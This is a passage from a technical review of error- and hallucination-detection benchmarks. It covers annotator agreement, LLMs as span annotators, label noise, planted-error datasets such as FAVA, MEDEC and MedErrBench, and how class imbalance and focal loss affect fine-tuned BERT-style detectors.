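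### Marking errors in the same translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long had people mark error spans, and they have more data on agreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the WMT23 test set, from a 2023 contest for translation metrics. The test set has three independent rounds of human annotation for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The annotators marked each error and gave it a category and a severity.

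Almaghout and colleagues compared the rounds with each other and with answers from four models given written guidelines: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. All figures below are F1 scores.

| What has to match | Person and person | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap between spans | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| The characters marked | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Span and severity, major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
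| Span and severity, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Span and category, mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Span and category, grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Span and category, omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Span and category, punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| That the text has no error | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 |

In the first row, two spans count as a match if they share even one character, yet professional annotators reached only 0.51. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about which errors exist, rather than where the spans begin and end.

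The best models matched people on mistranslations and grammar, and Qwen was slightly better than people at recognizing clean texts. People and models both did badly at recognizing clean texts, because the texts are several paragraphs long and at least one annotator usually finds a small fault. The models did much worse than people on minor errors and punctuation. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and three ran with little or no extended reasoning, so newer models may have closed some of the gap. The agreement of 0.51 between people doesn't depend on which models were tested.

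Annotators did not agree more closely under a simpler scheme. For a 2025 test set covering 14 language pairs, they labelled the severity of errors but not the category. The F1 for overlapping spans was 0.45 between annotators, compared with 0.30 or 0.31 between a model and a person. The texts and languages differed, so this is not a clean comparison of the two schemes.

In one language pair, English to Egyptian Arabic, the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the overall score of each translation, with an alpha above 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the annotators gave these a zero, as the guidelines required. The models were given the same rule but gave these translations high scores for accuracy, so alpha between models and people was negative.

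### Language models as annotators

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with crowdworkers on short texts written from structured data. Seven of the researchers first annotated the same 12 texts. Their average F1 with each other was 0.44, with credit for partial overlap if the error category was the same. To qualify for the main task, a crowdworker needed an F1 above 0.5 with the researchers' annotations on five of these texts. This threshold was higher than the researchers' own average, although they chose the five texts by hand and may have picked clear ones. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed.

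The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.33 against the crowdworkers' annotations when categories had to match. When categories were ignored, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both reached 0.46. Kasner and colleagues found that these two models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly agreed with crowdworkers at least as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The models were also much cheaper. o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts, while crowdworkers cost about $500.

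*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports lower figures on a commercial task, in which a model writes "highlights", one-sentence selling points based on a hotel's description. Two crowdworkers marked the errors in each of 496 highlights. The strict F1 in the table below requires overlapping spans of the same error type, and the lenient F1 requires only overlap. Most of the ranges arise because each model has two scores, one with each set of annotators.

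| Pair | Longer descriptions, strict | Longer, lenient | Shorter descriptions, strict | Shorter, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.19–0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o and person | 0.08–0.09 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Gemma 3 and person | 0.04–0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.20–0.23 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the human baseline, which is true for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, however, GPT-4o's strict F1 with one set of annotators was 0.147, above the 0.106 between people. When people agree this little, a model can match their level of agreement and still annotate badly. GPT-4o made 298 marks on the shorter texts, about twice as many as either set of annotators, and often gave nonsensical reasons for them.

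A model can agree with each of two annotators more than they agree with each other. Suppose annotators independently mark the first half of a contradiction 70% of the time and the second half 30% of the time. Two annotators will mark the same half in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always marks the first half will match each of them in 70%. The model scores higher because it is consistent, even though it finds the same contradictions as they do.

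Agreement is sometimes low because one annotator is unreliable. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human annotation agreed hardly at all, or less than chance, while Gemini agreed far better with one round than with the other. They suggest using models to flag suspect rounds for checking.

Models used as annotators can also give the wrong location for an error. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models to quote each error and give its start and end positions. At least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words, so the researchers searched for the quoted text to find each span. Scoring the positions as given would have produced very low scores for all four models.

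### How many labels are wrong

Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In TGEA, two reviewers checked every annotation and sent faulty ones back until they were satisfied. He et al. then checked a sample of 1,000 texts and found that 89.6% of detection labels, 88.5% of span labels and 84.3% of type labels were correct. The span figure is far above the 51.2% agreement in the trial. Review and training probably account for some of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things. A checker only has to decide whether a marked span is acceptable, and more than one span may be. For example, a checker would accept either "archery players" or "shot put", but two annotators who chose one each would count as disagreeing.

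The same sample shows that about one verdict in ten was wrong after the review. Crowdworkers' labels can be much worse. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 of the crowdworkers' annotations and judged 49 fully correct, 4 partly correct, 17 right about the problem but wrong about its category, and 31 incorrect. They could not decide on the other seven. Model annotations on the same task were fully correct about as often (52 of 108).

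They also found that only 51% of the characters in the model annotations they judged correct, including those from the propaganda task, overlapped with human annotations, even ignoring categories. The human labels therefore missed much of what the models correctly marked, and a benchmark built on those labels would count it as false positives.

In the hotel study, company experts checked 60 spans that crowdworkers had marked and found no error in 32 of them. The share of mistaken marks was higher for the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. Crowdworkers also agreed more on the longer descriptions. Two people who overlook the same sentence will mark the same correct phrase as an error, which raises agreement while making the labels worse.

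Huang and Lane examined the labels in SHAM-Bench another way, by checking how many of its 10,066 gold spans GPT-5-mini, working from instructions alone, had at least partly marked. It had marked 7,542, or 74.9%. This figure measures only recall, and even one shared word counted as a match. GPT-5-mini's spans were on average 23 words longer than the gold ones when it marked too much, and 31 words shorter when it marked too little.

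That left 2,524 gold spans with no overlap at all. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted these into five groups:

| Reason for the miss | Share of the 2,524 spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 gold spans, or 16% of the total, are faulty. Without them, GPT-5-mini would have found 89% of the gold spans instead of 75%.

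This estimate is uncertain. No expert checked GPT-5.4's decisions, and Huang and Lane describe the shares as approximate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would tend to judge that GPT-5-mini was right not to mark them. The category also mixes reasonable paraphrases that the annotators should have accepted with duplicates, sentence fragments and linking words, where the annotator may have noticed a real problem but marked the wrong words.

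On the other hand, the audit covered only the spans that GPT-5-mini missed, so some of the 7,542 others could be wrong too. Nobody counted the real errors that annotators left unmarked. The human checks of crowdworkers' labels found even higher rates of faulty marks, so 16% is not implausible. A sample of a few hundred spans, checked by people who did not know what either model had answered, would give a much more reliable figure.

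### What this does to scores and to training

Wrong labels limit the score that a perfect system can get. If 89.6% of TGEA's detection labels are correct, a system that was always right would have a measured accuracy of 89.6%. Its F1 would be even lower because erroneous texts are the minority. If the wrong labels were evenly divided, 5.2% of all texts would be wrongly marked as erroneous and 5.2% wrongly marked as correct. Since 25.9% of all texts have an error label, 20.7% of all texts would be correctly marked as erroneous. The perfect system would then have a precision and a recall of 20.7/25.9, for an F1 of 0.80.

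A system can score above this limit only by repeating the annotators' mistakes. He and colleagues report a human accuracy of 93.6% on their test set, higher than the share of labels their own check found correct. Either the people tested made some of the same mistakes as the annotators, or the test set had a lower rate of wrong labels than the sample they checked.

For spans, agreement between two people is a useful reference point but not a strict limit, since a consistent system can exceed it. Above that level, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better error-finding or better imitation of the annotators' habits. The level is an F1 of about 0.5 on the WMT23 translations and, even with lenient scoring, 0.34 or lower on the hotel highlights.

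Label noise also affects fine-tuned detectors, which learn from these labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out with enough examples, but a detector that learns consistent mistakes will be marked correct for repeating them on a test set labelled by the same annotators. Huang and Lane expect that poor labels will not change how detection methods rank across their whole collection. That may be too optimistic when only one of the methods being compared was trained on labels from the same project as the test set.

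False alarms by annotators are especially damaging when errors are rare. If 18% of the sentences in a corpus contain errors, roughly the proportion in TGEA 2.0, an annotator who catches 90% of those sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would label 94% of all sentences correctly. But about a fifth of the flagged sentences would contain no error, and a detector would be trained on them as examples of errors.

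Noise matters less for a benchmark that only has to rank the models that wrote the texts, because mistakes on single texts can average out over many. In the study by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.1's error counts for whole systems had a correlation above 0.90 with people's counts, even though the three people disagreed about several error types. Averaging helps less in a benchmark for finding errors, because each wrong label counts directly for or against the detector.

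### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to have several people annotate each text and keep the majority's answer, but this is expensive. Scarecrow's ten annotators cost $35 per paragraph, and tripling the annotation of TGEA 2.0 would have raised its cost from about 113,000 yuan to 340,000.

Voting also removes only the mistakes that annotators make independently. TGEA's annotators agreed on 87.5% of texts, the rate expected from two people who are each right 93.3% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three such people would be right 98.7% of the time. But a check by He and colleagues found only 89.6% of the labels correct, even after a review. Unless the checkers were unusually strict, the annotators probably made many of the same mistakes, and voting would have kept those.

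Majority voting also discards legitimate alternatives. If three of five annotators mark "archery players" and two mark "shot put", the majority label contains only "archery players", and a system that marks "shot put" scores zero.

Probabilistic labels address this by recording how annotators split. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in marking hallucinations in 14 languages, gave each character a probability equal to the share of annotators who had marked it. Systems also submitted probabilities, and the organizers measured how well these correlated with the annotators' probabilities. They also computed an IoU score on majority labels. In the archery example, "archery players" would have a probability of 0.6 and "shot put" 0.4. A system unsure between them could assign some probability to both and score well on correlation.

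Graded labels need more annotators than a majority vote does. With three people, the share who choose a label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 20 people, a true share of 50% would still typically be measured as anywhere from 39% to 61%. Schmidtová and colleagues used graded labels for whole highlights in a separate set of 120. They started with 30 judges per item and had 19 to 22 left after excluding everyone who missed an obvious planted error.

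A probability of 0.4 is also ambiguous, because two of five people may have chosen the other good repair or may have been careless. Removing careless annotators first helps, but only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks in the hotel study's span task, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. After spending almost £800, Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and subjective judgments.

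Lenient matching is easy to add because it only changes how a program compares the marks. In the hotel study, it raised agreement between people from about 0.20 to 0.34 on longer descriptions and from 0.11 to 0.28 on shorter ones. So some of their apparent disagreement was only about the type of error, but most of it remained. Lenient matching can also give careless answers good scores, as Span Coverage F1 did with single-character marks.

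Another option is to have a model mark likely errors first and people correct its marks. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators with this help marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5, agreed with each other more, and could have skipped enough clean passages to save 24% of the budget. Unaided annotators miss many errors, so the extra marks are useful if the errors are genuine. The better agreement is harder to interpret, because people who start from the same suggestions tend to make similar marks even where the suggestions are wrong. Such labels are also a poor basis for comparing people with the model that made the suggestions.

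## Tests built by planting errors

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this disagreement by planting errors in correct text. Whoever plants an error knows which words are wrong, what type of error it is, and that restoring the original wording corrects it.

*KnowLab_AIMed at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Wu, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a medical dataset. In a note about a man with a fever, a productive cough and a chest X-ray that points to pneumonia, the planted sentence names the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* as the cause instead of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. This substitution provides the gold labels for detection, location, type and correction.

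*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) builds a hallucination test by planting errors and gives the usual reasons for doing so. Natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to annotate, and they vary between models. Planting errors also makes it easy to produce new test items, which helps if models may have seen the old ones in training.

### FAVA's training data

Mishra and colleagues planted errors to train FAVA, a model that marks and corrects factual errors with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. (The errors in FAVABench, their test set, are natural, although Belikova and Rykov list it among the synthetic benchmarks.) The training set has 35,074 passages, of which 30,074 come from Wikipedia articles and 5,000 from question-and-answer pairs. It took four steps to make:

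1. ChatGPT rewrote each Wikipedia passage in a random genre, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message, with instructions to add no new information.
2. A language model inserted errors one type at a time, tagging each change with its type. ChatGPT inserted the contradictions and opinions, and GPT-4 the invented and unverifiable statements.
3. The researchers removed the tags to get the faulty passage that FAVA would read. The tagged and corrected version became the answer it should learn to give.
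4. They discarded passages in which the model had broken the rules, for example by inserting an error without tagging it. They also mixed in four other Wikipedia paragraphs as reference material.

The Wikipedia passages ended up with an average of 3.1 errors each. The whole set cost about $3,000 in model fees, or less than nine cents a passage. FAVABench's annotators earned about $3.50 per passage. At that rate, paying one person per passage to annotate 35,074 natural passages would have cost about $123,000.

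The labels are less certain than the design suggests. Human checkers scored 50 of the passages from 0 to 2 on whether the inserted errors followed the annotation scheme, and again on whether they were realistic and different from the examples in the instructions. A 2 meant that every error met the criterion, and a 1 meant that at least half did. The averages were 1.66 and 1.36. The second average implies that at least 32% of the passages contained an error that failed that criterion. Inserting all the error types at once gave lower averages of 1.1 and 0.9.

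One published example changes the name of a games console, the 3DO Interactive Multiplayer, to "3DO Interactive Singleplayer". A language model seems very unlikely to make that mistake on its own.

The rewriting step can also add errors before any are planted, and the researchers have a record only of the ones they plant. In the published samples, a brochure calls a family of fungi "a wonder to behold", and a text message about a novel ends with "Sounds intense!" These are opinions, which FAVABench's annotators might have marked as subjective, but they count as correct in the training data.

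### The mix of error types

Mishra and colleagues describe the planted error types as almost equally common, at about 15% each, but their detailed count, shown in the table, ranges from 14% to 21%. The table's figures for natural errors are the two conflicting sets for FAVABench. Where the table gives a range, it covers the three models that wrote the answers.

| Type | Planted | Natural, main text | Natural, appendix |
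|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 21.2% | 48.3% | 28.4% |
| Relation | 19.9% | 3–5% | 2.0% |
| Sentence | 15.3% | 18.1% | 6.1% |
| Invented | 14.6% | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| Subjective | 14.1% | 6–10% | 20.2% |
| Unverifiable | 14.9% | 6–10% | 40.3% |

Whichever figures for natural text are right, entity errors outnumber relation errors there by at least nine to one, but the two types are about equally common in the training data. A detector that has learned the planted mix will probably label too many errors as relation errors when it is unclear which of the two types they are.

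An even mix of error types gives a model enough examples of the rare types to learn from. Researchers control what they insert, so they could copy the natural mix instead, but they would first have to annotate enough natural errors to measure it. FAVA beat a prompted GPT-4 on FAVABench despite the mismatch between the even and natural mixes, although only FAVA had retrieved documents to check against.

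### Clinical notes with one planted error

Two medical benchmarks use the same sequence of detecting, locating and correcting an error. They test whether a system can find mistakes in clinical notes, not in its own output. Most of the planted errors are wrong answers from medical exams, written to tempt students, so they may have little in common with the mistakes language models make.

*Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that used 3,848 texts. Each text is either correct or has a single error, and 54.4% have one. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) explains how the same team made the texts. For 3,360 of them, annotators took exam questions that describe a patient and worked either the right answer or a wrong one into the description. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical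 students planted errors in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

Seventeen teams entered systems that had to flag the texts with errors, pick out the faulty sentence and rewrite it. The winner correctly judged whether a text had an error in 86.5% of cases and got the sentence right in 83.6%. But it had used the public collection of exam questions from which the organizers built most of the test, and they concluded that test answers had probably leaked. The table leaves out this team and another under the same suspicion, and adds later results from *MEDEC*.

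| System | Detection accuracy | Sentence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagging anything | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4, the organizers' baseline | 65.6% | 55.0% |
| Best contest result (two different teams) | 73.7% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Sentence accuracy counts a correct text as a success if the system flags no sentence, so GPT-4 scored only six points higher than a system that never flags anything. The doctors, who checked 569 of the 925 test texts, were ahead mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. For every error type, o1-preview caught more of the planted errors than either doctor did.

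The model o1-preview detected errors with 72.9% accuracy on the exam-based texts and 57.6% on the private hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models had seen the exam-based texts, which are public, in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes (75.0%) than on the exam-based texts (67.5%).

These scores are two years old, but the dataset is still in use. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested nine models on it, including GPT-5, and *Medmarks* (2026) uses it as part of a larger set of medical tests.

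*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to 1,024 English, 1,000 Chinese and 482 Arabic texts, about half of which contain an error. It doubles the number of error types to ten, with additions such as anatomy errors and misread lab values. Language models turned exam questions into notes, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and practising clinicians supplied cases for error types that the exams lacked. The table gives detection accuracy and then sentence accuracy for some of the 14 models tested.

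| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6%, 34.6% | 63.0%, 20.5% | 68.0%, 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4%, 16.8% | 70.5%, 45.5% | 59.8%, 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2%, 57.7% | 73.5%, 70.5% | 71.1%, 50.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 77.9%, 77.4% | 75.0%, 73.5% | 67.0%, 50.5% |

If sentence accuracy works as it did in the contest, a system that never flags anything would score 50% in English and Chinese, well above GPT-4o's score. The test sets are small (208, 200 and 97 texts), so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

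Two clinicians reviewed every text. They found that 7.5% of the English test items were labeled with the wrong error type, mostly through confusion between "management" and "treatment". About 12% of the Arabic items had medical problems, such as outdated procedures or corrections that did not apply. Ma and colleagues had the flagged items revised, but the review shows that planting errors doesn't by itself guarantee correct labels.

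### Cues and hidden errors

In both versions of the sentence in the pneumonia note, the doctors identify the bacterium by reviewing the imaging. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain the planted error, its explanation included the point that identifying the bacterium would take a laboratory test. The "correct" version is therefore doubtful too, but flagging it counts as a false positive. The untouched hospital notes may also contain real mistakes. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake.

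A system can also score higher by learning what kinds of error a benchmark's makers plant. Gundabathula and Kolar (2024), in *PromptMind Team at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, sorted the planted errors in the training data into categories and listed the categories in their instructions to GPT-3.5. Its detection accuracy on the validation texts rose from 48.8% to 58.4%, and its sentence accuracy from 22.5% to 38.6%. Part of this gain is legitimate, since "find the error" is a vague request and models tend to object to trivial things, but someone checking a real document has no such list.

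When a language model plants the errors, its style may give them away. *FRED* (2025), which plants errors in financial text, uses three models to reduce this risk. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly. They had the open model Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences in human-written reviews of machine-learning papers to misreport the papers. They then fine-tuned detectors on these reviews and tested them on errors planted by two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Detection F1 changed by only 0.01–0.02 on average.

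This shows that the detectors did not depend on the quirks of one model, but they may still have relied on a cue that all three models share. Every planted sentence in this dataset comes from a language model, while the correct sentences come from human reviewers, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing machine prose. That might help explain why a fine-tuned model with only 3 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.81 on single sentences, compared with 0.71 for a prompted GPT-5.2. Having a model reword some correct sentences without changing their meaning would test this. The problem is less likely in the exam-based medical texts, because the correct and faulty versions go through the same rewriting.

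### From planted errors to natural ones

Lin and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether training on planted errors helps a model detect real ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on planted errors and ran it on 1,161 unaltered reviews, in which human annotators had found 20 errors. The model caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Flagging 22% of the reviews at random would have caught four or five, so the model had learned something about real errors and not just the style of machine-written text.

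In practice, though, that false-positive rate means about 250 false alarms for 20 real errors, a precision of 7%. On planted errors, where about half of the reviews were faulty, a version of the same detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.85, which implies false alarms on about 4% of the correct reviews. At those rates, its precision would still have fallen to roughly 30% on natural errors because they are rarer. A higher rate of false alarms caused the rest of the drop. One likely reason for the higher rate is that Lin and colleagues planted errors only in reviews that agreed with the paper's overall assessment, so the detector had been exposed to few eccentric but accurate reviews. Some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper.

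The natural errors in this test were made by people. *HalluGen* (2025) reports a comparable experiment on errors made by image-restoration models. It trained a detector on errors planted in restored images and measured the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random faulty image above a random correct one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.91 for planted errors that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 for planted errors consistent with it, and 0.73 for the output of real restoration systems. The detector did better than chance on real output, but far worse than its score on the easier planted errors suggested.

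Natural errors can differ from planted ones in kind as well as in frequency. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites a 2023 argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that planted errors are fundamentally unlike the hallucinations of real translation systems, which may contain repeated phrases or text unrelated to the source. Planting usually changes one self-contained phrase. *ZINA* (2025) notes that one mistake in an image description often leads to others, so its planted errors are linked. Even then, the inserted errors often referred to words that were not in the text.

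Natural errors are hard to rely on because the best models make too few of them. *OptArgus* (2026), which checks mathematical models written by language models, has one test set with planted errors and another of 6,292 natural outputs. The natural set excludes outputs from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the 484 problems were too easy for those models to produce enough errors to annotate.

A compromise is to give models tasks they are likely to fail and annotate their output, as in the ReaLMistake benchmark. Belikova and Rykov call such data "semi-natural". Their examples include PsiloQA, which withholds the text needed to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild, which selects real user requests that tend to cause failures. The errors are genuine, but the kinds the setup provokes are more common than in ordinary use.

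## Experiments that fine-tune models to find errors

Ge and colleagues, like He and colleagues, trained detectors on the natural errors in their datasets. They started from Chinese versions of BERT, a language model that processes a whole text at once and is trained to fill in hidden words. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects both the word and the sentence around it. The researchers added an output layer that converts these numbers into a probability of error. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on sentences with gold labels.

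The BERT variants used in these experiments (ALBERT, RoBERTa and MacBERT) date from around 2020 and are tiny by current standards, so their scores are little guide to what models can do now. The results are still worth examining because much of the apparent failure came from how the researchers set up and scored the tasks.

### Detection with balanced classes

For erroneous text detection, He and colleagues trained on equal numbers of correct and erroneous texts, so that a detector could not do well by always giving the more common answer. TGEA's training set has 9,740 erroneous texts, so they must have left out about 18,000 of its 27,906 correct ones.

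| Detector | Accuracy, development set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| ALBERT | 63.59% | 63.30% |
| BERT | 65.15% | 64.94% |
| RoBERTa | 66.67% | 66.79% |
| People | 92.35% | 93.57% |

He et al. write that all the models beat chance by less than 14 points, but their own figures support this only for ALBERT. RoBERTa scored 16.8 points above chance on the test set, though still 27 points below people.

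It is not entirely clear whether the test set was balanced too. In the full test set, 3,488 of the 4,706 texts are correct, so labelling every text as correct would be 74.1% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of all three models. He and colleagues describe the task as a "balanced classification scenario", which suggests that they balanced the test texts as well. The 50% accuracy for random guessing doesn't show whether they did, because a coin toss is right half the time on any mix of texts.

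### The same detector at a lower prevalence

A detector that does moderately well on balanced data can look much worse when errors are rarer. Suppose a detector is right about 67% of erroneous sentences and 67% of correct ones, roughly RoBERTa's level on TGEA. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate (the share of correct sentences that the detector flags), its precision is

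$$P = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 sentences, first with half of them erroneous and then with the prevalence of TGEA 2.0.

| | 500 erroneous | 184 erroneous |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 335 | 123 |
| False alarms | 165 | 269 |
| Precision | 67% | 31% |
| Recall | 67% | 67% |
| F1 | 67% | 43% |
| F1 for marking everything | 67% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy for marking nothing | 50% | 82% |

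The same detector now produces more than two-thirds false alarms among its flags, because there are many more correct sentences for it to flag by mistake. To bring its precision back to 50% without missing more errors, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 33% to 15%.

The detector's F1 is 24 points lower at 18% prevalence than on balanced data, but it compares better with the trivial baseline of marking everything. Its F1 is almost the same as the baseline's on balanced data and 12 points higher at 18% prevalence. The comparison gets worse if the measure is accuracy and the baseline is marking nothing. The detector's 67% accuracy is higher than that baseline's on balanced data but 15 points lower at 18% prevalence.

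### Detection in TGEA 2.0

Ge and colleagues kept the natural share of erroneous sentences, 18.42%, in both the training and test data. They fine-tuned 12-layer versions of RoBERTa and MacBERT on 156,502 sentences. They also tried two loss functions meant to deal with the imbalance, α-balanced loss and focal loss. The table gives the test results, including the focal-loss runs from *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials*.

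| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking nothing | 81.58% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking everything | 18.42% | 18.42% | 100% | 31.10% |
| RoBERTa | 81.99% | 58.35% | 7.66% | 13.54% |
| RoBERTa, focal | 81.93% | 58.13% | 6.74% | 12.09% |
| RoBERTa, α = 0.3 | 80.50% | 44.08% | 21.93% | 29.29% |
| RoBERTa, focal and α = 0.3 | 80.47% | 43.80% | 21.26% | 28.62% |
| MacBERT | 82.07% | 59.96% | 7.94% | 14.02% |
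| MacBERT, α = 0.3 | 80.35% | 43.83% | 23.84% | 30.88% |
| People | 91.39% | 73.08% | 76.00% | 74.51% |

On the test set, no trained model achieved a higher F1 than marking every sentence as erroneous. On the development set, MacBERT with α = 0.3 beat that baseline by 0.01 points. RoBERTa's test accuracy of 81.99% is only 0.4 points higher than that of marking no sentences as erroneous. The percentages imply that RoBERTa flagged 473 of the 19,564 test sentences, of which 276 were erroneous and 197 correct, and that it missed more than 3,300 erroneous sentences.

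### How imbalance keeps a detector quiet

A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no decision is cross-entropy. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the gold label, the loss on that sentence is

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_t$$

For example, a model that gives a sentence a 10% chance of being erroneous has a loss of 0.11 if the label is "correct" and 2.30 if it is "erroneous".

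A model that cannot tell sentences with errors from those without has an average loss of 0.69 if it gives every sentence a 50% chance of error. If it gives every sentence an 18.4% chance, matching the prevalence, its average loss is 0.48, the lowest such a model can reach. So training soon pushes the probabilities down towards 18%.

From there, the model can raise the probability for sentences that look suspicious. A clue that doubles the odds of an error raises a sentence's probability from 18% to 31%. Detectors usually flag a sentence only when its probability is above 50%, which requires clues that multiply the odds by 4.4. A detector that picks up only weak clues will therefore flag very little, even if its probabilities are accurate. This fits the results well for RoBERTa, which flagged few sentences and was right about more than half of them.

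One remedy is to give the rarer class more weight in training. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, describe the α-balanced loss as a common method for this. It multiplies the loss on each sentence by a weight that depends on its gold label:

$$\text{CE}_\alpha = -\alpha_t \log p_t$$

One class has weight α and the other 1 − α. In Ge and colleagues' results, α = 0.3 raised recall, so correct sentences presumably had weight 0.3 and erroneous ones 0.7.

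The effect of these weights can be worked out exactly for a model that has learned the true probability q that a sentence is erroneous. To minimize the weighted loss, the model has to output

$$s = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,q}{(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q)}$$

which is above 50% whenever q is above α. Training with α = 0.3 and flagging at 50% thus amounts to ordinary training with a cutoff of 30%. The weights do not have to teach the model anything new about errors for recall to rise.

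With α = 0.3, RoBERTa flagged about 1,790 sentences instead of 473. It found 790 errors instead of 276, but false alarms rose from 197 to about 1,000. Of the extra flags, 39% were correct, compared with 58% of the original flags, though 39% is still twice the prevalence of errors. F1 more than doubled while accuracy dropped by 1.5 points, so whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

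Training on balanced data, as He and colleagues did, has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues liken fixing the ratio of positive to negative training examples to using an implicit α. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the discarded sentences.

### Focal loss

Focal loss adds a factor that shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right:

$$\text{FL} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\,\log p_t$$

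When γ is 0, this is the α-balanced loss. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best in their experiments. With that value, the α-balanced loss is multiplied by 0.01 when the model gives the gold label a probability of 0.9, and by 0.25 when the probability is 0.5.

Focal loss was developed for finding objects in photographs, where a detector checks up to 100,000 locations per image and nearly all of them are plain background. Each background location adds only a tiny loss, but together these losses can outweigh those from the few locations that contain an object. TGEA 2.0 is a poor match for this method because its training set has only 4.4 correct sentences for every erroneous one, and these models could seldom be sure that a sentence was correct.

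Unsurprisingly, then, focal loss didn't help. Without class weights, it lowered RoBERTa's F1 from 13.54% to 12.09%. Adding it to the α-balanced loss lowered F1 by 0.7 points for RoBERTa and 0.9 for MacBERT.

Focal loss also has a weakness when labels are noisy. Lin and colleagues point out that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model gets badly wrong. In their photographs, such examples were mostly hard cases, but in a corpus with many faulty labels, a good number will be sentences that the annotators mislabelled. A sentence whose gold label the model gives a probability of 0.05 has 58 times the loss of one at 0.95 under cross-entropy, and about 21,000 times under focal loss with γ = 2. The drops in F1 could reflect this weakness, but they are too small to show it.

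### How good the detectors were

RoBERTa did learn something about finding errors, because its flags were correct two to three times as often as flags placed at random. Its F1 was still below that of marking everything.

The models' cutoff was too strict. By Lipton and colleagues' rule, the best cutoff for F1 is half the best F1, which would have been around 20% given the estimate below. Even with α = 0.3, the models used a stricter cutoff and flagged only about one sentence in ten. A cutoff of zero marks everything, as the trivial baseline does, so tuning the cutoff for F1 on representative data should at least match that baseline. Ge and colleagues report results for only a few settings, and the models flag too few sentences in all of them.

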